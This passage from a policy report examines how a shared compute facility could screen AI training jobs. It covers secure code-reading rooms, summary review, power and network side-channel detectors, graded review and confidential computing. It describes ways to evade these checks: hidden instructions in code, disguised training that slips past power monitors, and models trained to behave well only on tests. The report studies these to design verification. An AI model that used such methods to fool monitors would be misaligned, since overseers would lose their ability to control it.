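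The closed area around a sensitive process step may be the most useful idea to borrow. A reviewer could treat an unpublished training method as a closed step and check only what goes in (the starting model, the data and the chip-hours) and what comes out (the finished model's results on agreed tests). This protects the method completely, provided that the rule is about inputs and outputs. But comparing inputs with outputs works for uranium because uranium is conserved, and a model's capabilities are not. A method inside the closed step could train the model to behave harmlessly on the tests and differently elsewhere, and the comparison would show no discrepancy. To detect this, the reviewer would have to read the code, which the applicant wants to keep secret.

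Covering up the sensitive parts works less well for code than for machines. An inspector can still see the size of a shrouded centrifuge and take a radiation reading through the cloth. When part of a program is blacked out, the inspector can see only how long it is, and a few dozen hidden lines could replace the declared data with something else. The applicant would have to prove by other means what those lines do.

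Random checks would also be much less effective for screening workloads than for inspecting uranium plants. Thirteen random visits have a better than even chance of catching the cheating uranium plant because it must keep undeclared cylinders attached for 19 days out of 351. If an applicant hides one forbidden instruction in one of 200 files, a reviewer who opens 13 files at random has a 6.5% chance of picking the right one, and might not recognise the instruction. Sampling would work better against violations that take up a lot of space or time, such as a large stock of prohibited data or a long undeclared run.

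Examination on the owner's premises carries over in principle, since an applicant could keep its code at its own office and let reviewers come and read it there. That stops the facility from accumulating a library of everyone's methods. It does nothing about what the reviewers remember, and an inspector who remembers part of a centrifuge still needs years of precision engineering to build one. Someone who remembers a page-long training method needs only a competent programmer and some computing time. (Lawyers in software disputes have tried to control the reading of source code much more tightly than nuclear inspectors control the reading of drawings.)

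That makes the choice of reviewers more important for AI than for uranium. An applicant should be able to refuse a reviewer who works for a rival, as a state can refuse an inspector, but the facility needs a limit on repeated refusals so that nobody can escape review by rejecting everyone. The nuclear timetable would be far too slow, because it allows 30 days to consider a name and the hospitals' job takes only two days to run. States and firms would have to approve a standing list of reviewers in advance, and it may be difficult to find enough people who understand the work and have no stake in it.

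## Can experts read source code without carrying it away?

When software companies sue each other in the United States, each side's experts often have to read the other's source code, the text that programmers write. They usually read it in a locked room, on a computer that holds the code and connects to nothing else, under terms called a protective order. No international body is known to screen AI workloads this way, but courts have ordered such rooms for ChatGPT's code and training data, and Britain has used a similar arrangement since 2010 to check equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

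### The rules of the room

A good template is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a model that parties adapt to their own case. Before an expert can see the code, the party that wants to use the expert must give the other side the expert's name, home city, résumé and current employer. It must also list everyone who has paid the expert for relevant work in the past five years and every case in which the expert has testified in that time. The other side has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides, and the objector has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need. Experts cannot be past or present employees of either party or its competitors, or people already expected to join any of them. In AI, the rule on past employees would exclude many of the people best able to judge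 a workload.

The code sits on a secured computer without internet or network access, normally at the office of its owner's lawyers. Readers can search the code but not copy it. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record or transmit anything. Some orders are stricter. In a 2013 patent case, according to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court approved a ban on phones, in place of which Apple promised the readers a landline, and made them take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied.

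Readers may ask for paper copies of limited portions that they reasonably need for court papers or testimony. They must keep the paper locked up, make no scans, and record the name of everyone who inspects the code. The model order sets no page limit. In 2014, Apple asked another California court to presume that any request over 30 pages was excessive and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014) reports that the court rejected the numbers as arbitrary. Even a 30-page limit would not protect a training method that fits on one page.

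An AI facility could be stricter than a court by requiring reviewers to leave their notes in the building. Lawyers need notes and printouts to argue about the code before a judge, but a reviewer mostly has to report a decision.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other news publishers brought similar suits. The court allowed the publishers to examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The training data needed different rules because it was too large to read and the publishers' experts had to run searches on it.

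*Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets such rules for data that Microsoft held from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Microsoft learns each reader's name five business days in advance. Readers show government photo identification, sign a log when they enter and leave, and keep phones, cameras and drives outside the room. Microsoft may watch them only from outside the room. Readers can leave searches running overnight. Any extra software requires Microsoft's approval and normally seven days' notice.

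Readers type notes on a separate computer. The notes may contain counts, file sizes and descriptions of particular items, but none of the data itself. Readers copy them out under supervision at the end of each day. To request a printout, a reader saves the passage in a special folder, and Microsoft has seven business days to provide the printout or object. These terms suit news articles, which are valuable mainly as exact text. They would protect a training method poorly, because readers could describe it in their own words.

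OpenAI's own data went into a separate "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where OpenAI supplied the laptops. OpenAI and the news publishers suing it agreed on the rules in October 2024, after months of negotiation. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said that lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November when OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one machine on 14 November (Austin, 2024). OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names that made it useful. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested.

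In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI also refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. They say they then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. They allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content while telling the court that it had no efficient way to do so. This is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit. But the loss of files is undisputed, and it shows the danger of letting the inspected party administer the reviewer's computer, whether that party acts in bad faith or makes a mistake. If an applicant hosted the reading room at its own office, the facility should probably supply and maintain the machine, with the applicant checking it for hidden recorders.

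### Was the code they read the code that ran?

Governments also read suppliers' code outside lawsuits. Since 2014, Microsoft has run transparency centres on its premises where officials from participating governments can examine source code for Windows and other products. There seems to be no detailed public account of what they found. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), in the English town of Banbury, is much better documented because its oversight board published annual reports.

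Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board. The staff held the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically after six months. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, Huawei approved the building as safe enough to hold all its source code. Staff could do core work only inside the building, so the pandemic cut the centre's output in 2020.

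A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that telecoms equipment runs. Reading the source is useful only if that source produced the binary in the network. To test this, the centre tried to rebuild the product from the source it held and compare the result with Huawei's binary. The two files can differ, since a build can insert harmless details such as the date, but someone must be able to explain every difference. The board calls a successful match "binary equivalence".

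The centre first tried in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. It seems to have sent the full code only from 2017. By 2018 the centre had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks.

When the centre investigated the other products, it found that Huawei's process for building software was disorderly. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. In 2019 the board therefore concluded that nobody could be confident that the source code the centre had read was precisely what ran in British networks.

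The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports a match for eight builds. Each match took special effort, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) again counted eight builds that matched in 2020.

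A compute facility has an easier task because it runs the machines itself. It can take the files that the reviewer has read, build the program from them, and refuse to start anything else. For this to work, the approved package has to include everything that affects the job: the applicant's code, the software libraries, the settings, the starting model and the data. The facility would record a commitment, a short fingerprint of the whole package, and compare it at launch. Programs that download components as they start would have to bring them along. (Hardware can also attest to which program is running, which matters most if the facility itself cannot read the code.)

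Changes after approval are harder to handle. Engineers on a long training run often fix bugs or adjust settings partway through, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If the facility accepts changes without review, it soon has little assurance about what is running, but a full review each time leaves expensive chips idle. A sensible compromise is to show the reviewer only the changed lines and whatever depends on them, though Huawei's patches were so large that this would have saved the centre little work. The hospital consortium's job takes only two days, so it could run unchanged or start again.

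A match also does not show whether the code is safe, as the 2019 report points out. The centre's readers found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, but the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The record therefore shows that readers can find careless mistakes, and is much weaker evidence that they would find an instruction that a skilled programmer had deliberately hidden.

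### What readers remember

A well-run room protects model weights and large sets of records much better than an algorithmic secret, which a reader can remember. A US federal appeals court accepted in *In re Deutsche Bank*, a 2010 decision about patent lawyers, that even honest people have trouble setting aside what they have learned. The usual remedy is a ban on related work. Under an optional clause of the Northern District's model order, anyone who has seen the other side's highly confidential material may not help to write or amend patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. This prevents a lawyer from shaping a client's patent to cover a rival's secret product. It doesn't stop an expert from taking a job with a competitor, although a footnote suggests that courts may restrict an expert's other work while the case lasts.

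AI companies use bans of this kind too. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* forbid a subcontractor's staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval. The ban would not cover someone who starts working for a rival after finishing at OpenAI.

A compute facility could demand a longer break, but few good engineers would accept one without generous pay. HCSEC had six resignations in 2019 from a staff of about 39. If a facility lost reviewers at that rate and barred each from AI development for two years, about twelve former reviewers would be under the ban at any time. Enforcement would also be uncertain, because California, where much of the industry is based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. The ban might therefore need the force of a treaty or national law.

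Mixed-nationality teams could deter a reader from photographing a screen or approving a friend's job, because colleagues from rival states watch one another. But they cannot stop readers from remembering what they see, and they give more governments a person who knows the secret. If each reader independently had a 2% chance of passing a method on, the chance of a leak would be 2% with one reader and 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% with a team of five. Britain avoided this problem at Banbury by relying on its own security clearance, but a facility whose members distrust one another's vetting could not do the same.

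Liability works best when a leak leaves evidence. In 2014 a judge in the Northern District of California ordered Samsung's law firm to pay over $2 million in costs after a poorly redacted expert report disclosed confidential terms of Apple's patent licences to dozens of Samsung employees. Emails and copies of the report showed where the information had gone. A remembered idea leaves no such evidence, and the accused can say that they thought of it themselves. The room's log can prove that a reader saw the method, and a dated fingerprint can prove that the applicant had it first, but neither proves that the reader passed it on. An applicant would also need a court with power over the reader, and there might not be one when the facility is international.

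No public study seems to have measured how often any of these remedies prevents a leak. Companies' continued litigation under protective orders is some evidence that they find the risk tolerable, but only weak evidence, because a company that has been sued has little choice. An applicant whose method is worth billions would be right to treat every reader as someone who may eventually use it.

### How long a review takes

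The Huawei reports allow a rough estimate of reader time. In 2018 the centre had 38 staff and completed 42 evaluations. In 2019 it had 39 staff and produced 54 evaluations and assessments. Assuming 220 working days a year, each took about 200 staff days in 2018 and 160 in 2019. These figures are too high for the hospitals, because they include managers and people who built tools, and because telecoms products are far larger than a typical fine-tuning program.

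Adding up the hours for each task gives a smaller estimate. If the consortium wrote 5,000 lines of code and two reviewers each read all of it at 200 lines an hour, the reading takes 50 hours in total. Allowing 10 hours to sample the data and 20 to check the settings and write up the result brings the total to 80 hours, or ten working days. The table prices each case at an assumed $100 an hour.

| Case | Reader time | Cost |
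|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' job (assumed) | 80 hours | $8,000 |
| News publishers' searches, part of November 2024 | Over 150 hours | Over $15,000 |
| One HCSEC report, 2019 | About 1,270 hours | $127,000 |
| One HCSEC evaluation, 2018 | About 1,590 hours | $159,000 |

Running the job on 64 chips for two days would cost about $7,700 at $2.50 per chip-hour, slightly less than the cheapest review.

Reviewers could not read all of the patient data. Its ten billion tokens are roughly 7.5 billion words, which would take one person about 280 working years at 250 words a minute. In ten hours, a reviewer could read some 500 notes of 300 words each. If 0.6% of the notes, or about 60 million tokens, were really pathogen data, a random sample of 500 notes would still miss all of it one time in twenty.

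The consortium would also want to remove names and other identifying details before anyone read the notes, but redaction can remove too much. In the New York Times case, OpenAI used an AI tool to redact 20 million ChatGPT conversations before handing them over. The News Plaintiffs say that the tool made over 19 billion redactions and that the judge called the result "unusable".

Having people read the code becomes impractical when a facility runs many small jobs. A facility with 10,000 chips could run about 28,500 jobs the size of the hospitals' in a year. If each review took ten working days, the facility would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers, while Banbury had to work hard to keep 39.

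Reviewers could save time by reading common code only once. If the hospitals used a standard fine-tuning program that reviewers had already approved, the facility could check the program's fingerprint, and a reviewer would need to read only the settings, perhaps in an hour or two. The reading room would then be used mainly for applicants with unusual code, who are also the most likely to have a method worth remembering.

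## How much can a reviewer judge from a summary?

The simplest way to screen a job without reading the applicant's code is for the reviewer to decide from a few pages the applicant writes about it. Public supercomputing centres already allocate computing time in roughly this way. This works well for some of the reviewer's questions, but for others the reviewer has only the applicant's word.

A useful summary would have seven items:

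| Item | What it helps the reviewer answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the job is for, and who answers for it | Whether the stated purpose is the real one |
| Starting model, with its fingerprint | Which model the job builds on, and how much compute went into it | The history of a model that nobody has registered |
| Parameter count and training method | How much compute the job should need | Whether the program really uses that method |
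| Amount and origin of the data | What kind of data goes in | What the files actually contain |
| Planned compute | How large the job is | Very little, since the facility has meters |
| Expected outputs | Whether the job trains a model, and how large a file should leave | What the new weights have learned |
| Test report | What the starting model can do, and which tests the finished one will face | Skills that nobody thought to test |

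Besides metering the compute and checking the fingerprint, the facility can measure the size of the outgoing files. If the hospitals declare an add-on of a few hundred megabytes and the program tries to send out 140 gigabytes, something is wrong. But the facility relies on the applicant for the origin of the data, the purpose and the test scores, which matter most if the rule is about dangerous abilities.

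### What applicants already disclose

The closest existing equivalent to a shared international facility is probably EuroHPC, through which the EU and many European countries buy supercomputers and share time on them. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), applicants filled in an online form and attached a document on the project's scope and plan. The centre that hosted the machine checked whether the job was technically feasible. Two independent experts then scored the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan. To pass, a proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total.

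Applicants could get a fixed allocation of 32,000 node-hours this way on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Each node has four H100 chips, so this was 128,000 chip-hours, about forty times what the hospitals need. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is still open and also relies on a technical review and expert readers. Its next cut-off is 11 December 2026. Successful applicants get six months of access, starting within a month of the cut-off.

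EuroHPC's expert reviewers judge whether a project is good, but a facility under a cap would also need to know whether the project is allowed. The only rule about use in EuroHPC's 2024 call was that applicants promise not to use the results for military purposes, and the call described no way of checking that promise. EuroHPC's experience is therefore decent evidence that experts can judge feasibility and merit from a proposal, but it hardly shows whether they can detect false claims.

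The confidentiality terms would worry an AI developer. A proposal must list its algorithms and give figures for how well they run in parallel, according to a University of Stuttgart guide. Applicants under the 2024 call also had to let EuroHPC publish their final report, with the team's names, a year after the allocation ended. EuroHPC's draft contract with the hosts of its machines (EuroHPC JU, 2022) has a confidentiality clause, but applicants are not parties to that contract. According to the *Privacy Policy* of FF4EuroHPC, a related funding scheme, outside evaluators will keep proposals on their personal computers, possibly outside Europe. These arrangements may be fine for academic scientists, who expect to publish, but a page-long description of a training method would not be safe under them.

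Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates models rather than machines, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep confidential technical documentation, which covers the architecture, parameter count, training compute and origin of the data, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public summary is deliberately coarse. Developers report the amount of text on the Commission's template in ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that range corresponds to between 4.2 × 10²⁰ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, so an outsider can't use it to check the compute.

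Article 91 of the same law lets the Commission demand any further information it needs to assess compliance, provided that it states its purpose and specifies what it wants. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then request access to the model and its source code. Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary information and delete it once they no longer need it. A developer that supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

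The duties to document and publish have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), as has the duty of confidentiality. The powers in Articles 91 and 92, and the fines, have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The powers are only four months old, so there is little public evidence yet of how far officials will go beyond the documents or how well they will protect the information they obtain.

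### Does the compute add up?

A reviewer can test parts of a summary against each other. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation again, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain. Two plus four gives the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token:

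compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The hospitals' job again comes to 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. Their 64 chips together do 2.56 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so the job should take about 164,000 seconds, or 46 hours. The consortium's request for two days fits this estimate.

An example in the Commission's guidelines fits the same formula. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In another example, 370,000 hours on H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, and at that speed the hospitals would finish in 37 hours.

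So the estimate is rough. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission accepts an error of 30%. If the facility did the same, it would not question the hospitals' job if it ran for anywhere from 32 to 59 hours.

Suppose the job runs for twenty days instead. The chips would then do 4.4 × 10²² operations, more than ten times what the summary accounts for and enough to train the model on about 105 billion tokens. There could be an innocent reason, such as the program passing over the records ten times or spending most of its time waiting for data. But the summary doesn't explain the other eighteen days, so the reviewer has good grounds to ask about them.

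The calculation also depends on the training method. If the consortium trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, the program skips about a third of the work, and the job should take only about 30 hours. An applicant that declared full fine-tuning but trained an add-on could use the remaining time, roughly 15 hours on 64 chips, for something else, and the metered total would still match the declared one. Models that use only some of their weights for each token raise a similar problem. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute.

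Like the meter, the sum gives the same result for pathogen data as for clinical notes. An applicant could also mix the two. The 30% margin leaves room for three billion undeclared tokens, about 12 gigabytes of text, and an applicant that replaces some of the declared records with undeclared data doesn't need the margin.

A reviewer can't see a forbidden purpose in a summary either. A model that summarises notes for doctors and one that picks out expensive patients for an insurer could be trained on the same records in the same 46 hours. Agreed tests on the finished model might reveal suspicious knowledge of pathogens, but they probably wouldn't distinguish the doctors' model from the insurer's.

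### Watching power and traffic

The facility can also monitor a job from the outside while it runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. Training stands out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the program changes the weights. During the update, the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, and its power draw dips.

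Rahman and Tajdari used the counters built into the chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. Across nine models of Nvidia chip, they distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The owner of a data centre could forge these readings, which is a serious weakness when the owner is the one being checked. At a shared facility, the one being checked is the applicant, who controls its own program but not the machine that runs it. The results therefore apply better to a shared facility than to most of the treaties that verification researchers have in mind.

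Detection is less accurate when applicants disguise training. The best disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests mixed long stretches of ordinary use with brief updates to a small add-on. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. After they added a rule to detect the dip in power at each update, it caught at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's detector reached only 43–87% against unfamiliar disguises from an evader who had studied an earlier version of it.

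However, disguising training reduces its speed, by between 28% and 69% for Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises. Jobs spread over several chips are also harder to hide, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the multi-chip training they had disguised.

A facility could instead check whether a job looks like the work its applicant declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 while it ran a model or sat idle, and used software to flag anything that looked different from those recordings. The software caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a 10,000-chip facility would get over 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate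 the rate reliably, so someone should measure it properly before a facility relies on this method.

The check can also fail without warning if someone trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed one disguised run entirely. A shared facility could largely avoid this problem by making the recordings itself, with software it knows.

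All three studies test whether a detector can tell that a chip is training a model, which the hospitals have already said theirs will do. Detecting training would therefore confirm one line of their summary but reveal nothing about the records. None of the studies tested whether a detector could distinguish clinical notes from pathogen data, and a power reading seems unlikely to, since the chips do much the same arithmetic on both. The detectors are more useful when an applicant has promised to run a model without training one.

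Power is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, so the same amount of electricity can run very different numbers of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could miss on Nvidia A100 chips. The worst-case bound is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed the declared capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

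That bound is pessimistic, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the strictest extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. If these figures held for the hospitals' two days, 0.41 would be almost 20 hours on all 64 chips, and 0.059 would be just under three hours.

A power meter for the whole building gives less detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale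 tests, this disguise required nearly twice as much compute, or more, to reach the same result. The power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The hospitals' 64 chips would use too little power to be picked out from a large building's total, so a facility would have to meter them separately.

Network traffic also shows this rhythm. According to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's networking equipment, one slow machine in a large training job makes all the healthy ones alternate between sending at full speed and doing nothing. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes how operators can combine network readings with job logs to see each job's pattern of communication. Engineers developed both methods to find faults, and neither paper gives evidence that these methods would expose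 cheating.

A facility can also limit traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could then run a model that answers users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. The hospitals' whole job would fit inside one group, so the limit would not hinder forbidden fine-tuning on that scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a monitor on a building's outside links. It is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent the job.

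These measurements can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model switches between its parts. A detailed power recording therefore needs about as much protection as the application itself.

The detectors can work with much less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 of their measurements and lost little accuracy, and the simulated building meter needed only two readings a second. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, describes such coarse data as an advantage where parties fear for their secrets. A facility could also delete the recordings as soon as the software has produced a result. But even infrequent readings show when a developer trains and how often a run fails, and nobody seems to have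 tested how much a rival could infer from them.

### When may the reviewer ask for more?

Reviewing a summary exposes less than any other form of review, because the reviewer doesn't see the applicant's code, data or weights. For the same reason, an applicant willing to lie about its data or purpose will probably get through. Fines and later audits may discourage lying, but they come after the job has run.

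Graded review is meant to improve on summaries alone without requiring reviewers to read everyone's files. Every applicant submits a summary, and certain signs of risk give the reviewer a right to see more. EuroHPC already varies its procedure with the size of the request. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* describes rolling assessment for its Playground and Fast Lane modes and two cut-offs a month for large-scale requests. Peer review for EuroHPC's regular supercomputer projects takes four months, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025).

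The AI Act uses training compute as its main indicator of systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry that risk, and its developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks. For a shared facility under a strict cap, job size would be a poor indicator on its own, because a small fine-tuning job on pathogen data could be more dangerous than a large one on clinical notes. The facility would also have to consider the category of data, the starting model and any mismatch between the summary and the metered usage.

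One objection to graded review is that a reviewer who may ask for more "in case of concern" will always find a concern. Reviewers have an incentive to do so, since approving a dangerous job may end their careers, while demanding too much only annoys an applicant. If the triggers for asking are vague, graded review could turn into full review for everyone, with the summary as extra paperwork.

Reviewers should see only the evidence needed to resolve a particular warning sign. If the job runs 30% longer than the calculation allows, the reviewer may see the training log but not the patient records. If the applicant declares biological data, the reviewer may have that data sampled or scanned but may not access the code. An unregistered starting model would have to pass the agreed tests before the job begins.

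Article 91 of the AI Act requires officials to specify what they want and why. Article 92 is looser, because the officials who want access also decide whether the earlier answers were "insufficient". Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A facility could similarly require a second reviewer, from a different country, to approve each demand for deeper access.

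Applicants can work around precise triggers. If the facility publishes a 30% margin, a dishonest applicant knows how much extra computing they can use without prompting a deeper review, and they can split a job that is too large into two smaller ones. The facility would need to add up the computing requested in related applications. It should also pick some jobs at random for deeper review, so that no applicant can be sure reviewers will read only the summary.

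A made-up example illustrates how many reviewers this might require. Suppose that one in a thousand jobs breaks the rules at the earlier facility, which has 10,000 chips and runs 28,500 small jobs a year. Suppose also that the signs flag 90% of the jobs that break the rules and 3% of the rest, roughly the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's detector misclassified other work as training. The reviewers would then open about 880 applications a year. At ten working days each, this would take 40 people, about as many as worked at Banbury, compared with 1,300 to read every application.

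Only about 26 of those 880 jobs would break the rules. The applicants behind the other 854 would have to expose code or data although they had done nothing wrong, and some of them would have secrets worth stealing. Graded review makes the reviewers' workload manageable, but the deeper check still has to carry a risk low enough for honest applicants to accept.

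## Can a facility run code and models that it cannot read?

An applicant that satisfies the reviewer with a summary must still give its files to the machines that run the job and the people who administer those machines. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the files while the job runs, because the chips need unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are still far too slow for large models. Confidential computing decrypts the data only inside protected parts of the chips, called trusted execution environments. If this works as designed, the facility's staff can run the hospitals' job without being able to read patient records or copy usable weights, but the reviewer can't read them either.

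Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) defines three roles. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and design. The data owner wants to hide the model's inputs and outputs. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can't read the model or the data. In the hospitals' case, the model owner is the developer that licensed the 70-billion-parameter model, the data owner is the consortium, and the service provider is the facility. Each assumes that the other two may try to steal from it. The paper covers only running finished models, so applying it to the hospitals' fine-tuning goes beyond its scope. It also includes no role for a reviewer, since a commercial cloud doesn't usually need one.

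### Following the hospitals' job

The protection starts with a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each AI chip during manufacture and never exposes to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Anyone can check a signature from that key against NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that it came from a genuine chip. The main processors, from Intel or AMD, have their own keys. When the AI chip starts up, it loads only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.

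The facility then starts a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated inside the server. An administrator can normally read all of a virtual machine's memory, but here the processor encrypts it with a key that the administrator's software cannot reach. Data for the AI chips is encrypted while it passes through a shared staging area, the "bounce buffer", and each chip decrypts what it receives. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, note that data in the AI chip's own memory is not encrypted. The design relies on that memory being inside the chip package, where it is hard to tap.

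As the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads and combines the fingerprints into a measurement. Changing one character of the program changes the measurement. The processor and the AI chips then sign reports, together called the attestation, that contain the measurement and their own firmware versions and settings. Each report includes a fresh random number from whoever requested it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

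So far, the server has received the developer's 140 gigabytes of weights and the consortium's 40 gigabytes of records only in encrypted form. The keys are on two key servers outside the facility. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the virtual machine obtains them. The virtual machine sends its reports to a key server, which passes them to a verification service. That service compares the measurement with the approved value and may check with NVIDIA or Intel that the hardware is genuine. The key server sends the key only if everything matches, and in a form that only this virtual machine can open.

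The developer and the consortium should each run their own key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the facility ran them, its staff could bypass the release policy and decrypt the weights. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for such policies, the Weight Custody Manifest, which also lets the owner withdraw access later. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and doesn't check the AI chip's signature, so an applicant would still have to test the standard on the facility's own machines.

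Once it has both keys, the program decrypts the files inside the protected environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed of about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted path into an AI chip. At that speed, the 140 gigabytes take about 14 seconds to load. Training then runs as it would on any other machine, except that the chips disable their debugging connections and performance counters, which an outsider might use to infer secrets.

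When the job ends, the program encrypts the new weights before they leave the protected environment. The developer and the consortium have to agree in advance who gets the key. After full fine-tuning, the new weights contain the developer's original work and possibly fragments of patient records, so each side has a reason to keep them from the other. The choice is easier if the job trained only an add-on, because the consortium can take the add-on without the developer's weights ever leaving in readable form.

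The table shows who can see what, assuming that the program is a standard one that everybody has read.

| Step | Developer | Consortium | Facility staff | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the program | The program | The program | The program | The program |
| Upload | Its own weights | Its own records | Two encrypted files and their sizes | Fingerprints of the files |
| Attestation | The signed reports | The signed reports | The signed reports | The signed reports |
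| Key release | That its key went to the approved program | The same for its own key | Encrypted messages | Nothing, unless the owners share their logs |
| Training | Progress messages that the program may send | The same | Chips in use, time, power, amount of traffic | The facility's meter readings |
| Return of an add-on | Nothing readable | The add-on | An encrypted file and its size | The size of the file |

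The facility could keep the encrypted files after the job ends, and somebody could read them later if a key leaks or the encryption fails. Patient records stay sensitive for decades, so even a much later leak could do harm. Neither owner can reliably verify that the facility deleted every copy.

### How many chips can share the protection?

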